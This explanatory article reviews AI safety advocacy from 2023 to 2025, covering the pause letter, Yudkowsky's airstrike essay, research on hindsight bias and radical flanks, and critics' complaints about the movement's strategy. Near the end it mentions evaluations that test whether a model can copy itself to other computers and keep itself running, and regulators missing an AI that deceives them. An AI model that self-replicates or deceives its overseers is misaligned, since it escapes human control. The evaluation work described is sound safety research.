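# Strategic errors and overreach by AI safety advocates, 2023–2025

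## AI safety advocates, their gains in 2023 and the retreat that followed

AI safety advocates are people and groups who press governments for policies against catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as engineered pandemics, attacks on infrastructure, or AI systems that their makers can no longer control. In 2023, presidents and prime ministers listened to them. By the middle of 2025, the United States had dropped its main federal rules on AI safety, and both Britain and the United States had removed the word "safety" from the names of the institutes they had founded to study it. Governments' retreat from supporting binding rules on the most advanced AI between 2024 and 2025 led to a number of published post-mortems. Some fault the advocates themselves for asking for too much too early or for trusting the wrong allies.

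### Who the advocates were

The best-known campaign groups were the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. PauseAI, a volunteer group that started the same year, held street protests. Much of the money came from a few donors. The largest was Open Philanthropy, which drew mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another was Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Many of the people involved had come through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

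Academics gave the cause credibility. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook. Its advocates also included safety researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, some of whom wanted rules for their own employers' products. AI ethics researchers, who work mainly on present harms such as bias and surveillance, were mostly a separate camp.

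The AI safety "movement" had no members, leader or vote, and its parts often worked against each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of extinction from AI for two decades, refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it was too weak. PauseAI protested outside companies where other advocates worked. Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute and also led an early funding round for Anthropic, which later trained the kind of model the institute wanted to pause.

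The policy writer Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, traces much of the later trouble to a "strategic design decision" to build an elite movement that briefed decision-makers and had little to offer the general public. The movement did follow that pattern, but nobody was in a position to choose it. Dozens of funders and groups each found that talking to officials worked, and kept doing it. Responsibility for faults in a letter or bill therefore lies with the people who wrote and signed the letter or drafted and sponsored the bill, rather than with the movement as a whole.

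### What they won and what they lost

In 2023 politicians knew that they did not understand AI and were willing to say so. Advocates could offer ministers a clear explanation from a famous scientist, along with a warning about the risks. Leicht credits Rishi Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent advocates for two of the biggest early wins, Britain's AI safety institute and the first international summit on AI safety. This is one commentator's interpretation, and ChatGPT would have brought AI to a prime minister's attention without advocates' help. Still, advocates clearly had a large influence on what governments did with their new interest.

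| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter. |
| May 2023 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asks the US Senate for a licensing agency. The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction. |
| July 2023 | Seven American companies promise the White House that they will test their models before release. |
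| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order that obliges developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. |
| November 2023 | At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU sign a declaration on AI risk. Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes. |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, with duties for makers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for what people had earlier called foundation models. |
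| May 2024 | At a second summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies promise to publish plans for handling severe risks. |
| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day in office. |
| February 2025 | The third summit in the series, in Paris, goes by the name "AI Action Summit". The United States and Britain decline to sign its declaration. Britain's institute becomes the AI Security Institute. |
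| June 2025 | The American institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. |
| July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. |
| August 2025 | The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply. |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower California law centred on transparency. |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws. |

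The last entry concerns preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Lathrop GPM's law firm alert *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI* (2026) places it in a series of federal actions on AI that began on the first day of Trump's second term.

The advocates had some lasting successes. Both institutes kept working under their new names, the European duties took effect on schedule, and California enacted a law. Most of the gains they lost had been easy to undo from the start. The companies' promises were voluntary, the summit declarations were not binding, and a president can revoke an executive order. Of the large wins of 2023, only the EU's Act became a statute, and it survived best.

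American policy moved partway back toward oversight in 2026. In June, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. By early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on advanced AI in Congress, one of which would require official approval before release.

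### The terms of the dispute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability of its time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it stopped being one as better models overtook it. Because the set of frontier models keeps changing, a law cannot simply list the models it covers. Legislators needed a measurable criterion, and most chose the amount of computation used in training.

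The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The total number of FLOP that a developer uses in training is the model's training compute. A common rule of thumb estimates it from the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and its training tokens (the word fragments it learns from):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵.

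A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. Biden's order required reporting above 10²⁶ FLOP. The larger model in the example would therefore be subject to the extra European duties but not the American reporting requirement, and the smaller model would be subject to neither. Thresholds are convenient for regulators because developers can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, but compute is only an indirect measure of danger.

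An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta released Llama 2 this way in July 2023, while OpenAI kept GPT-4 on its own servers, where it could refuse a user or withdraw the model. Meta could not recall the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded, so any rule that requires developers to keep control of their models after release is hard to apply to open-weight models.

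Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before training or releasing a model, just as a company needs a regulator's approval before selling a new drug. A duty to report is much lighter, since the developer tells the government what it is doing and carries on. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is lighter still. Developers may share their models early if they choose, and the order says its provisions on frontier models do not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

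### Telling an error from hindsight

Anyone who writes a post-mortem knows how things turned out, and is therefore prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event, once it has happened, as more likely than it looked beforehand. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) treats this bias as a form of overconfidence, because people who find the past unsurprising may often be surprised by what happens next.

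*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes the classic 1975 experiment. Students read a short passage about the war that broke out in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who read only the passage put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, while those whose passage ended with the news that the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. False endings also raised the estimates. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of that at 38.4 per cent, against 21.3 per cent among those given no ending. Across 24 such comparisons, students rated the reported outcome as more likely every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

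The students also rated the importance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the British had won rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. People presumably judge the objections raised in 2023 in a similar way. The objections that events seemed to confirm now look more important than they did then, and the rest have been forgotten.

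Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, both from studies that also looked at symptoms of depression. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

Outcome bias is a different mistake, and the evidence for it is firmer. People know the odds the decision-maker faced but still judge the decision by its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described a physician who goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients and otherwise relieves pain and adds years of life. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues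 (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the test with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found a larger gap, with averages of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Even the 44 participants who said the outcome should not count rated the decision lower when it had gone badly.

A sound decision can still fail. Suppose a road-safety group can back a seat-belt bill this year or hold out for a stricter one next year. This year's bill would save ten lives a year and has a 70 per cent chance of passing. The stricter bill would save twenty but has only a 20 per cent chance. The group backs this year's bill because it would save seven lives a year on average, compared with four for the stricter one. A week before the vote, the police arrest the bill's sponsor for fraud, and the bill dies. The group was still right not to wait, because it took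 the better bet, which had a 30 per cent chance of failing. But it would have made an error if its own lawyer had warned in January that the police were looking into the sponsor and nobody had followed up.

Results still have some value as evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, and can help people estimate the odds more accurately for the next decision of the same kind. A bad outcome is a good reason to open an inquiry, but the inquiry then has to look beyond the outcome. Four questions cover most of what it has to examine.

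1. Did informed people object at the time? With enough onlookers somebody objects to everything, so the objection has to come from a person who knew the matter, and it has to name the problem that later arose.
2. Was a better option available? It must have been open to these particular people, with the money, allies and information they had then. If every alternative was as bad or worse, the choice was unlucky at most.
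3. Did the act cause the harm alleged? Here the comparison is with what would have happened otherwise. If an election would have swept a policy away in any case, then a clumsy letter two years earlier did not cost the advocates that policy.
4. Was the substance later borne out? Advocates can be right about a danger and still campaign badly against it, or campaign well on a claim that turns out to be false.

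The first two questions establish whether there was an error, and the third whether it did damage. The fourth needs more care because it relies on knowledge the decision-makers didn't have. It can show that a warning was true, but not that a tactic was wise. Outcome bias also works in both directions. The losses of 2025 make the choices of 2023 look worse than they were, and the partial recovery of 2026 could just as easily make them look better.

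## Who blames the advocates, and for what

Critics of the advocates disagree about what they did wrong. Some say the advocates asked for too much and created their own opposition. Others say they asked for too little, talked only to officials and kept their real opinions quiet. Insiders were making both complaints before the retreat began, and those early complaints are better evidence than anything people wrote after the losses of 2025.

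### Complaints from inside the field

Euan McLean collected the earliest broad set of criticisms. He asked 17 AI safety experts whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes, and published their answers in May 2024. Biden's executive order was still in force then and Newsom had not yet vetoed SB 1047, so the experts were not explaining a policy defeat.

| Complaint | Respondents, of 17 |
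|---|---|
| Too much reliance on theoretical arguments, mainly those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic into existence | 5 |
| Too much deference to a few leading thinkers | 4 |
| Too close to the leading AI companies | 3 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |
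| Neglecting the public and government policy | 3 |

These counts are minimums because McLean's interviews were loosely structured, and a topic that came up in one might never come up in the next. Three respondents thought calling for a pause was a mistake and one favoured a pause, but the interviews don't show what the other 13 thought about it. McLean also asked only about mistakes, and he sorted the answers into themes himself. His sample of AI safety experts can't show how senators saw the advocates. The most common complaint was largely about how researchers reason about future AI, which has little to do with losing a vote.

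The respondents contradicted each other on the political questions, and most of those cited here criticised somebody else's strategy. Four thought some voices were too extreme or too strange, mentioning Yudkowsky's certainty of disaster and PauseAI's protests. David Krueger, an academic, thought people in the field were too scared to use blunt phrases such as "AI might take over". Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, criticised the AI company Conjecture for attacking sensible proposals because they did not go far enough. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, condemned colleagues who put their hopes in back-room deals with AI companies.

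### Asking for too much

A few weeks later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who then led its policy work, published the essay *GPT-2, Five Years On*. He had been at OpenAI in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. By 2024 anyone could train a model of that class for about $20, as Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark concluded that people can be right about where a technology is heading and still have little chance of predicting when it will get there. He therefore preferred a few policies that would be useful in any future to a large bet on one forecast.

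He then argued that the more a proposal rests on a frightening forecast, the more power it hands to a regulator, and that governments rarely give power back. He had come to oppose licences for AI developers, burdens on large open-source models, worldwide halts and new bureaucracies. People who think they are fighting for the human race see no reason to compromise, and so they overlook how their demands sound to everybody else. He warned that their actions "naturally create and equip an army from the present". The only measure he still confidently supported was government monitoring of what AI systems can do.

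Clark had an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic would have needed the licences he opposed. But he also took the dangers seriously, knew the field, and named the problem months before the defeats, so his warning counts as an informed objection at the time. Trump undid Biden's order in a day, which is hard to reconcile with Clark's claim that governments never give power back, though his own example was a permanent agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The army he warned of did appear. In August 2025 investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political fundraising committees with more than $100 million, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025). But the advocates' demands may not have created it, because companies with that much at stake might have fought modest rules too.

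The policy analyst Dean Ball gave the advocates some advice after the veto of SB 1047, and Leicht offered a fuller diagnosis in early 2025, after the Paris summit. He argued that the expert briefings of 2023 had stopped working because politicians now believed, often wrongly, that they understood AI and no longer wanted to be taught. He added that the experts no longer seemed neutral, because an aide could find out with one search which side each had taken on SB 1047.

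Advocates who can no longer rely on a good first impression need another way to influence politicians, and Leicht considered three. The first was public opinion, but voters who tell pollsters they support safety rules rank the subject far below other concerns. The second was party support. The Democrats had not adopted the cause, and few of them protested when Vice President JD Vance disowned "safety" as the theme of the summits, yet Republicans still punished it as a Democratic policy. The third was "Secret Congress", Washington's name for bipartisan lawmaking that attracts little attention. It works for measures that carry little political risk, and AI safety had become too risky.

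Leicht advised advocates to give up some demands outright, because renaming "safety" as "security" wouldn't fool anyone. He also told them to refuse "poisoned wins", including another fight like SB 1047 and alliances with unions or environmentalists. California passed a narrower law that September, and three months later Trump signed his order against state AI laws, so both Leicht and the advocates he was warning could cite later events in their favor.

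By late summer 2025 some advocates wanted to recruit the public, and Yudkowsky was about to publish a popular book. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, predicted that recruiting the public would do more harm than good. He argued that a mass movement needs a fixed demand, while good AI policy keeps changing. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, it would by then have been campaigning for something unworkable. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everybody can see whether fewer people die on the roads. People can't see a drop in the risk of extinction, so he expected members to drift toward causes they can feel, such as jobs or resentment of technology companies.

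Leicht also worried about money. Politicians care about 5,000 activists mainly as a sign of what many other voters feel, and that sign is worthless once it emerges that wealthy donors recruited them. Leicht is a policy researcher and commentator, so the expert advocacy whose reputation he wants to protect is close to his own work.

### Asking for too little

The opposite charge is at least as old. In autumn 2023 Connor Leahy and his co-author Gabe accused fellow advocates of lying. Leahy ran Conjecture, the company that Hubinger criticised, and was campaigning for a halt to work on AGI, meaning AI that can do whatever people can. He and Gabe kept meeting advocates who thought a halt would be best but that governments wouldn't agree to one. These advocates reasoned that anybody who asked for a halt would look extreme and would not be heard on smaller measures, so it was better to ask for the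 smaller measures and avoid saying anything strictly false.

Leahy and Gabe called this lying because it predictably leaves listeners with a false belief. They also thought it was bad tactics, because politicians judge which opinions are respectable (the Overton window) partly by what experts say in public. If most worried experts endorse something milder, the few who ask for a halt look like cranks, and the next expert has even more reason to keep quiet. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models grow more capable. Advocates praised these promises loudly but mentioned their wish for a halt quietly or not at all. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could then present a halt as the most extreme position.

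Commenters on the post raised two good objections. One pointed out that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it might pass, provided he doesn't hide his preference. Another asked whether the quiet experts wanted a halt at all. Leahy and Gabe relied on private conversations that nobody else could check, and their standard makes ordinary disagreement look like concealment. McLean's interviews slightly support the second objection, since one respondent favored a pause and three opposed it, though they too were speaking on the record.

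Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose to say openly that it wanted the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It argued that strong enough laws would come only once policymakers understood why. Even Clark, who opposed a shutdown, found the directness striking.

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, complained about staff and money. The centre lobbied Congress for compulsory audits of advanced models and for an office that could block their release. It had at most ten full-time employees and held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Green-Lowe was startled by how many congressional staffers had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. In spring 2025 he began a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The first appealed for funds, without which the centre would close within 30 days. He argues in the series that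 donors should fund groups like his, so his figures need some checking.

Mass_Driver (2025) estimated in *We're Not Advertising Enough* that American AI governance had more than three researchers for every advocate. He used websites and LinkedIn profiles to arrive at 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, a ratio of 3.6. He kept the list private, so outsiders can't easily check how he sorted people. He left out his own staff, but counting all ten as advocates only lowers the ratio to 3.1.

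He argued that this was the wrong way round. A surveyor who greatly helps a crew of 1,000 builders is almost no help to a crew of two. Research on AI policy likewise depends on people to take it to legislators, and there were too few of them to present what researchers had already produced.

Funders had reasons to hold back. In *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a former staff member conceded that the centre had hired too fast, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding members to disagreements over direction. Failed advocacy can also do more damage than failed research, which usually just wastes effort, because it can make an issue partisan or fix a bad rule in law. The same writer put advocacy's share of AI safety funding at under 3 per cent, which looks low even for a donor who takes those dangers seriously.

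Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) added that the advocates drew on too narrow a section of society. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. A poll the year before had found that every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the campaign group Humans First, argued that the movement would have to recruit people through their worries about jobs, surveillance and children. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs his own group, made a similar argument. Both men have an interest in it because their organisations would help to build the broader coalition, just as Green-Lowe's organisation would have received the lobbying money.

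### Where the two camps collide

The camps agree on some points. Leicht and McCoy both think that politicians had nothing to fear from ignoring the advocates. Leicht and Green-Lowe both regret that the cause acquired a Democratic label. In the discussion under *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), Green-Lowe called it careless to push for an executive order with no Republican support. Different advocates may also have made opposite mistakes, since an open letter can be too blunt in the same month that a Washington think tank is too coy.

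Their claims about cause and effect are harder to reconcile. Clark's argument implies that if every researcher who privately wanted a halt had said so in October 2023, opponents of regulation would have organised sooner and the retreat would have come earlier. Leahy and Gabe's argument implies that licensing would then have become the moderate option and stood a better chance. A mass movement in 2023 would have discredited the experts on Leicht's view, but given them some voters to point to on McCoy's. At most one side of each disagreement can be right, and no government or campaign tested either scenario.

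Leicht also has to reconcile his complaint in one essay that AI safety had no voters behind it with his warning in a later one against recruiting them. He proposes narrow groups that represent a real constituency on a particular issue. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Such groups can pressure politicians without carrying the safety label, though he offers little beyond this one example.

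The best real case is the Senate's near-unanimous vote against the moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht credits popular feeling, which reached senators through the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. The vote supports the second camp's claim that public pressure can win, but Leicht thinks it won because nobody could trace it back to AI safety donors, and PauseAI's contribution was small compared with Bannon's.

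### What a radical wing does to moderates

Other movements have had the same quarrel. Social scientists have studied how a movement's extreme wing affects its moderates, which they call the radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the extremists make the moderates look reasonable and negative if they make the whole movement look unreasonable. A PauseAI volunteer, replying to a researcher who posts as Buck, claimed that his own group had a positive effect and said that a radical flank "primes an audience for moderate persuasion".

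Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven large American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. He found that moderate groups received more money, much of it from white donors, as more radical ones rose (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). Historical evidence of this kind can't show which came first, since a group may turn radical because a moderate rival is winning all the attention.

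*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the animal rights experiment, participants read about one group whose description varied, then about a moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. The first group wanted either kinder farming or an end to all use of animals, and its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and doused meat trucks with blood. Participants supported the moderate group more if they had read about the blockades and blood than if they had read about peaceful marches. An experiment on climate groups gave the same result. The difference was small in both experiments, at about 0.14 standard deviations.

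Only radical tactics increased support for the moderates. Radical aims greatly reduced support for the group that held them and did not reliably help the moderates. This counts against the hope that calls for a worldwide shutdown will help advocates of audits, because radical AI safety advocates have mostly been radical in their aims rather than their tactics. Yudkowsky wrote essays, a handful of activists went on hunger strike in 2025, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.

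Evidence from a real campaign points the same way as the experiments. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* describes a survey of 1,415 British adults before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. A United Nations climate conference overlapped with the protest and may explain some of the rise. But awareness of Just Stop Oil had no clear link with support for climate policies, and there were weak signs that people who already disliked the movement became more opposed to those policies. For a group that wants a law passed, these effects on policy support matter more than goodwill toward Friends of the Earth.

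Other results are mixed. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found that a radical wing raised support for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people, but instead lowered support for the radicals in an American one with 455. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies in which such protest put people off the activists without reducing support for the wider movement.

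Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only where the public sees two clearly separate groups. He doubts that AI safety can meet that condition, because few people outside the field know its factions and the same donors may pay for both the protests and the policy papers. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that opponents can cancel the benefit by tying the moderates to the radicals. They also note that their participants read about both groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easier to see.

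Two episodes support his point about the lack of separation. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement. It parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down, words he later said he regretted. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after an attack with a Molotov cocktail on Altman's house. Transformer reported that the man had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI immediately condemned the attack, but journalists still reported his connection to the group.

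## The March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause

Critics who think the advocates asked for too much often cite the pause letter first. Yudkowsky and others thought it asked for too little, and he explained in TIME that week why he had not signed.

### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, checked by independent auditors, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

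Further down, the letter listed measures to develop with policymakers, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

The institute based part of its justification on a recent OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used. The drafters replied, "We agree. That point is now." OpenAI had described a step to take later, if conditions warranted it, but the institute called for it immediately and without that condition.

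Future of Life Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Everyone else first saw it when asked to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565. Very few of them could have carried out the pause themselves. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes three researchers from DeepMind and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. It also includes Emad Mostaque, who ran the rival developer Stability AI, and Musk, who had set up his own AI company that March. Critics could therefore suspect that some signatories wanted time to catch up.

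Some of the early signatures were false. The letter leaked onto social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters added the names of people who had never seen it. One was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said he disagreed with its premise. The institute tightened its checks and by 31 March vouched for the names at the top of the list. The mistake was careless and gave reporters an easy story in the first week, but there is no sign that it affected policy.

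### Airstrikes in TIME

Yudkowsky's article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), appeared on 29 March. He wrote that it had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half that time, so he considered six months far too short. He wanted every large training run shut down, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and a worldwide cap on computing power, lowered over time.

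Yudkowsky drew the most attention for writing that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Vice's headline was about an AI theorist who preferred nuclear war to advanced AI. At a White House briefing, reporters laughed when one of them read out Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

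His defenders replied that he was describing how states might enforce a treaty, and that treaties on dangerous weapons need some force behind them. That is partly fair, but he explicitly said the threat also covered countries that had never signed. Six months later Nora Belrose, a researcher at the AI group EleutherAI, was still quoting the sentence as evidence that a pause could end in war.

The institute had no part in the article, so its letter can't be faulted for what the article said about airstrikes. But the two appeared in the same week on the same subject, and a reader who saw only the headlines could easily have taken them for one campaign.

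### Faults that critics saw at once

Within days of the letter, people were asking what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, what anyone expected to achieve in six months, and whether other countries would catch up. The institute's FAQ is good evidence that these objections did not depend on hindsight.

The institute answered the first by suggesting that a pause "could, for example" apply to training runs above some amount of compute. It did not say how much, who would check or what would happen to a company that cheated. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used for GPT-4, so its competitors could not have worked out where the limit was. The FAQ also said that the companies probably wanted a pause themselves and kept going only because they feared one another. If so, the plan depended on each company being able to confirm that the others had stopped. The letter called for the pause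 to be "verifiable" but did not explain how to verify it.

The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. There, biologists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. They had far less money at stake than AI companies did in 2023.

The length was arbitrary too. The institute conceded that the measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It also said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but the same could be said of safety research. The pause might have changed little at the leading company, since Altman told the Senate in May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months.

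When the six months ran out on 22 September 2023, no company had paused and no catastrophe had happened. A year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director and the letter's organiser, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had if anything sped up. Nobody had forecast a disaster within six months, so it is unfair to treat the absence of one as a failed prediction, as some critics do. The signatories argued that developers should be confident of safety before they build. Still, the drafters had chosen the words "immediately" and "now" and had given the public a date on which to check, and anyone who checked could reasonably think the alarm had been premature.

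The last complaint is that the letter left moderates with a lasting label. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, said in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* that the drafters had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. "It hurts the cause," he said. Inflection trained large models, so Hoffman was hardly neutral. Amodei, who thinks the risks are serious, offers some support. In an essay covered in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026), he wrote that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had often relied on exaggerated language. But he was criticising a style of argument, and Yudkowsky's article fits his description better than the letter does.

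### What followed, and what the polls can show

The letter's supporters judge it instead by whether it brought concerns about AI into the open. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in September 2023 that it had made it socially acceptable to voice a worry that many people had kept to themselves. Tallinn said in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known and to see how people responded.

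In its March FAQ, the institute described its "central hope" as a real pause by the companies, but it also said the letter could help to "channel the political will" for other measures. Public attention was therefore one of the aims from the beginning, though the institute gave it more prominence once the pause had failed. By September, Aguirre was telling Axios that the coming British summit was the best hope of slowing AI down.

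In those six months, Congress held hearings on large-scale risks, the White House obtained its voluntary promises from the companies, Britain announced its summit, and EU legislators strengthened their draft law. The institute lists most of these as things that happened "since" the letter, which is true but doesn't show that the letter caused them. The clearest link it offers is to a smaller result than a summit or an executive order. It said UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had used the letter to press member states to move faster on a set of ethical principles.

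The polls have the same problem. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent of 11,004 adults in December 2022 to 52 per cent of 11,201 in August 2023. The question was identical in both surveys, and the letter came out between them. But the first survey took place about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and by the second, people had also seen the release of GPT-4, Hinton's departure from Google to speak about the risks, the statement on extinction and months of news coverage.

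A few days after the letter, the pollster YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and 69 per cent supported it. YouGov began the question by telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter asking for a pause, which probably raised the figure. It also had no earlier answers to compare the figure with. To isolate the letter's effect, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question just before and just after the letter, or show the letter to half of a random sample.

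### The debate of September 2023

As the six months ended, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, about pausing AI development. Everyone who took part thought AI could be dangerous. Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in the movement, summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023) and sorted the opinions into five groups.

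| Position | Proposal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Stop for six months or another fixed period | Careful companies lose ground and little else changes |
| Surgical pause | Stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as the lead over rivals lasts | Nobody may recognise the moment |
| Regulatory pause | Stop until a capable regulator is in place | The regulator may block nearly everything, or miss an AI that deceives it |
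| Total stop | Ban advanced AI for as long as possible | Better chips and methods make the ban harder to enforce every year |
| No pause | Carry on, and study safety on each new model | Safety research may not keep up |

The organisers could not find anyone to defend the first position, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Alexander called it a "watered-down compromise that nobody really supported". People had signed because it was the closest available option to what they did support. This is the most damaging evidence against the letter's wording, because it comes from people on the same side and predates the political losses.

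An anonymous researcher at a major AI company argued for conditional pauses. Regulators would set tests for dangerous abilities, and a developer whose model passed them would have to pause until it could show that the danger was under control. The tests might come from ARC Evals, a group that checked whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. A developer might have to pause once its model completed ten of the group's twelve tasks.

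The researcher argued for waiting because safety researchers would have stronger models to study by then, and evidence of real danger would make governments willing to stop for longer. The researcher also argued that a conditional rule would be easier to pass, because no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. The researcher worked for one of those companies and so had a stake in that last point.

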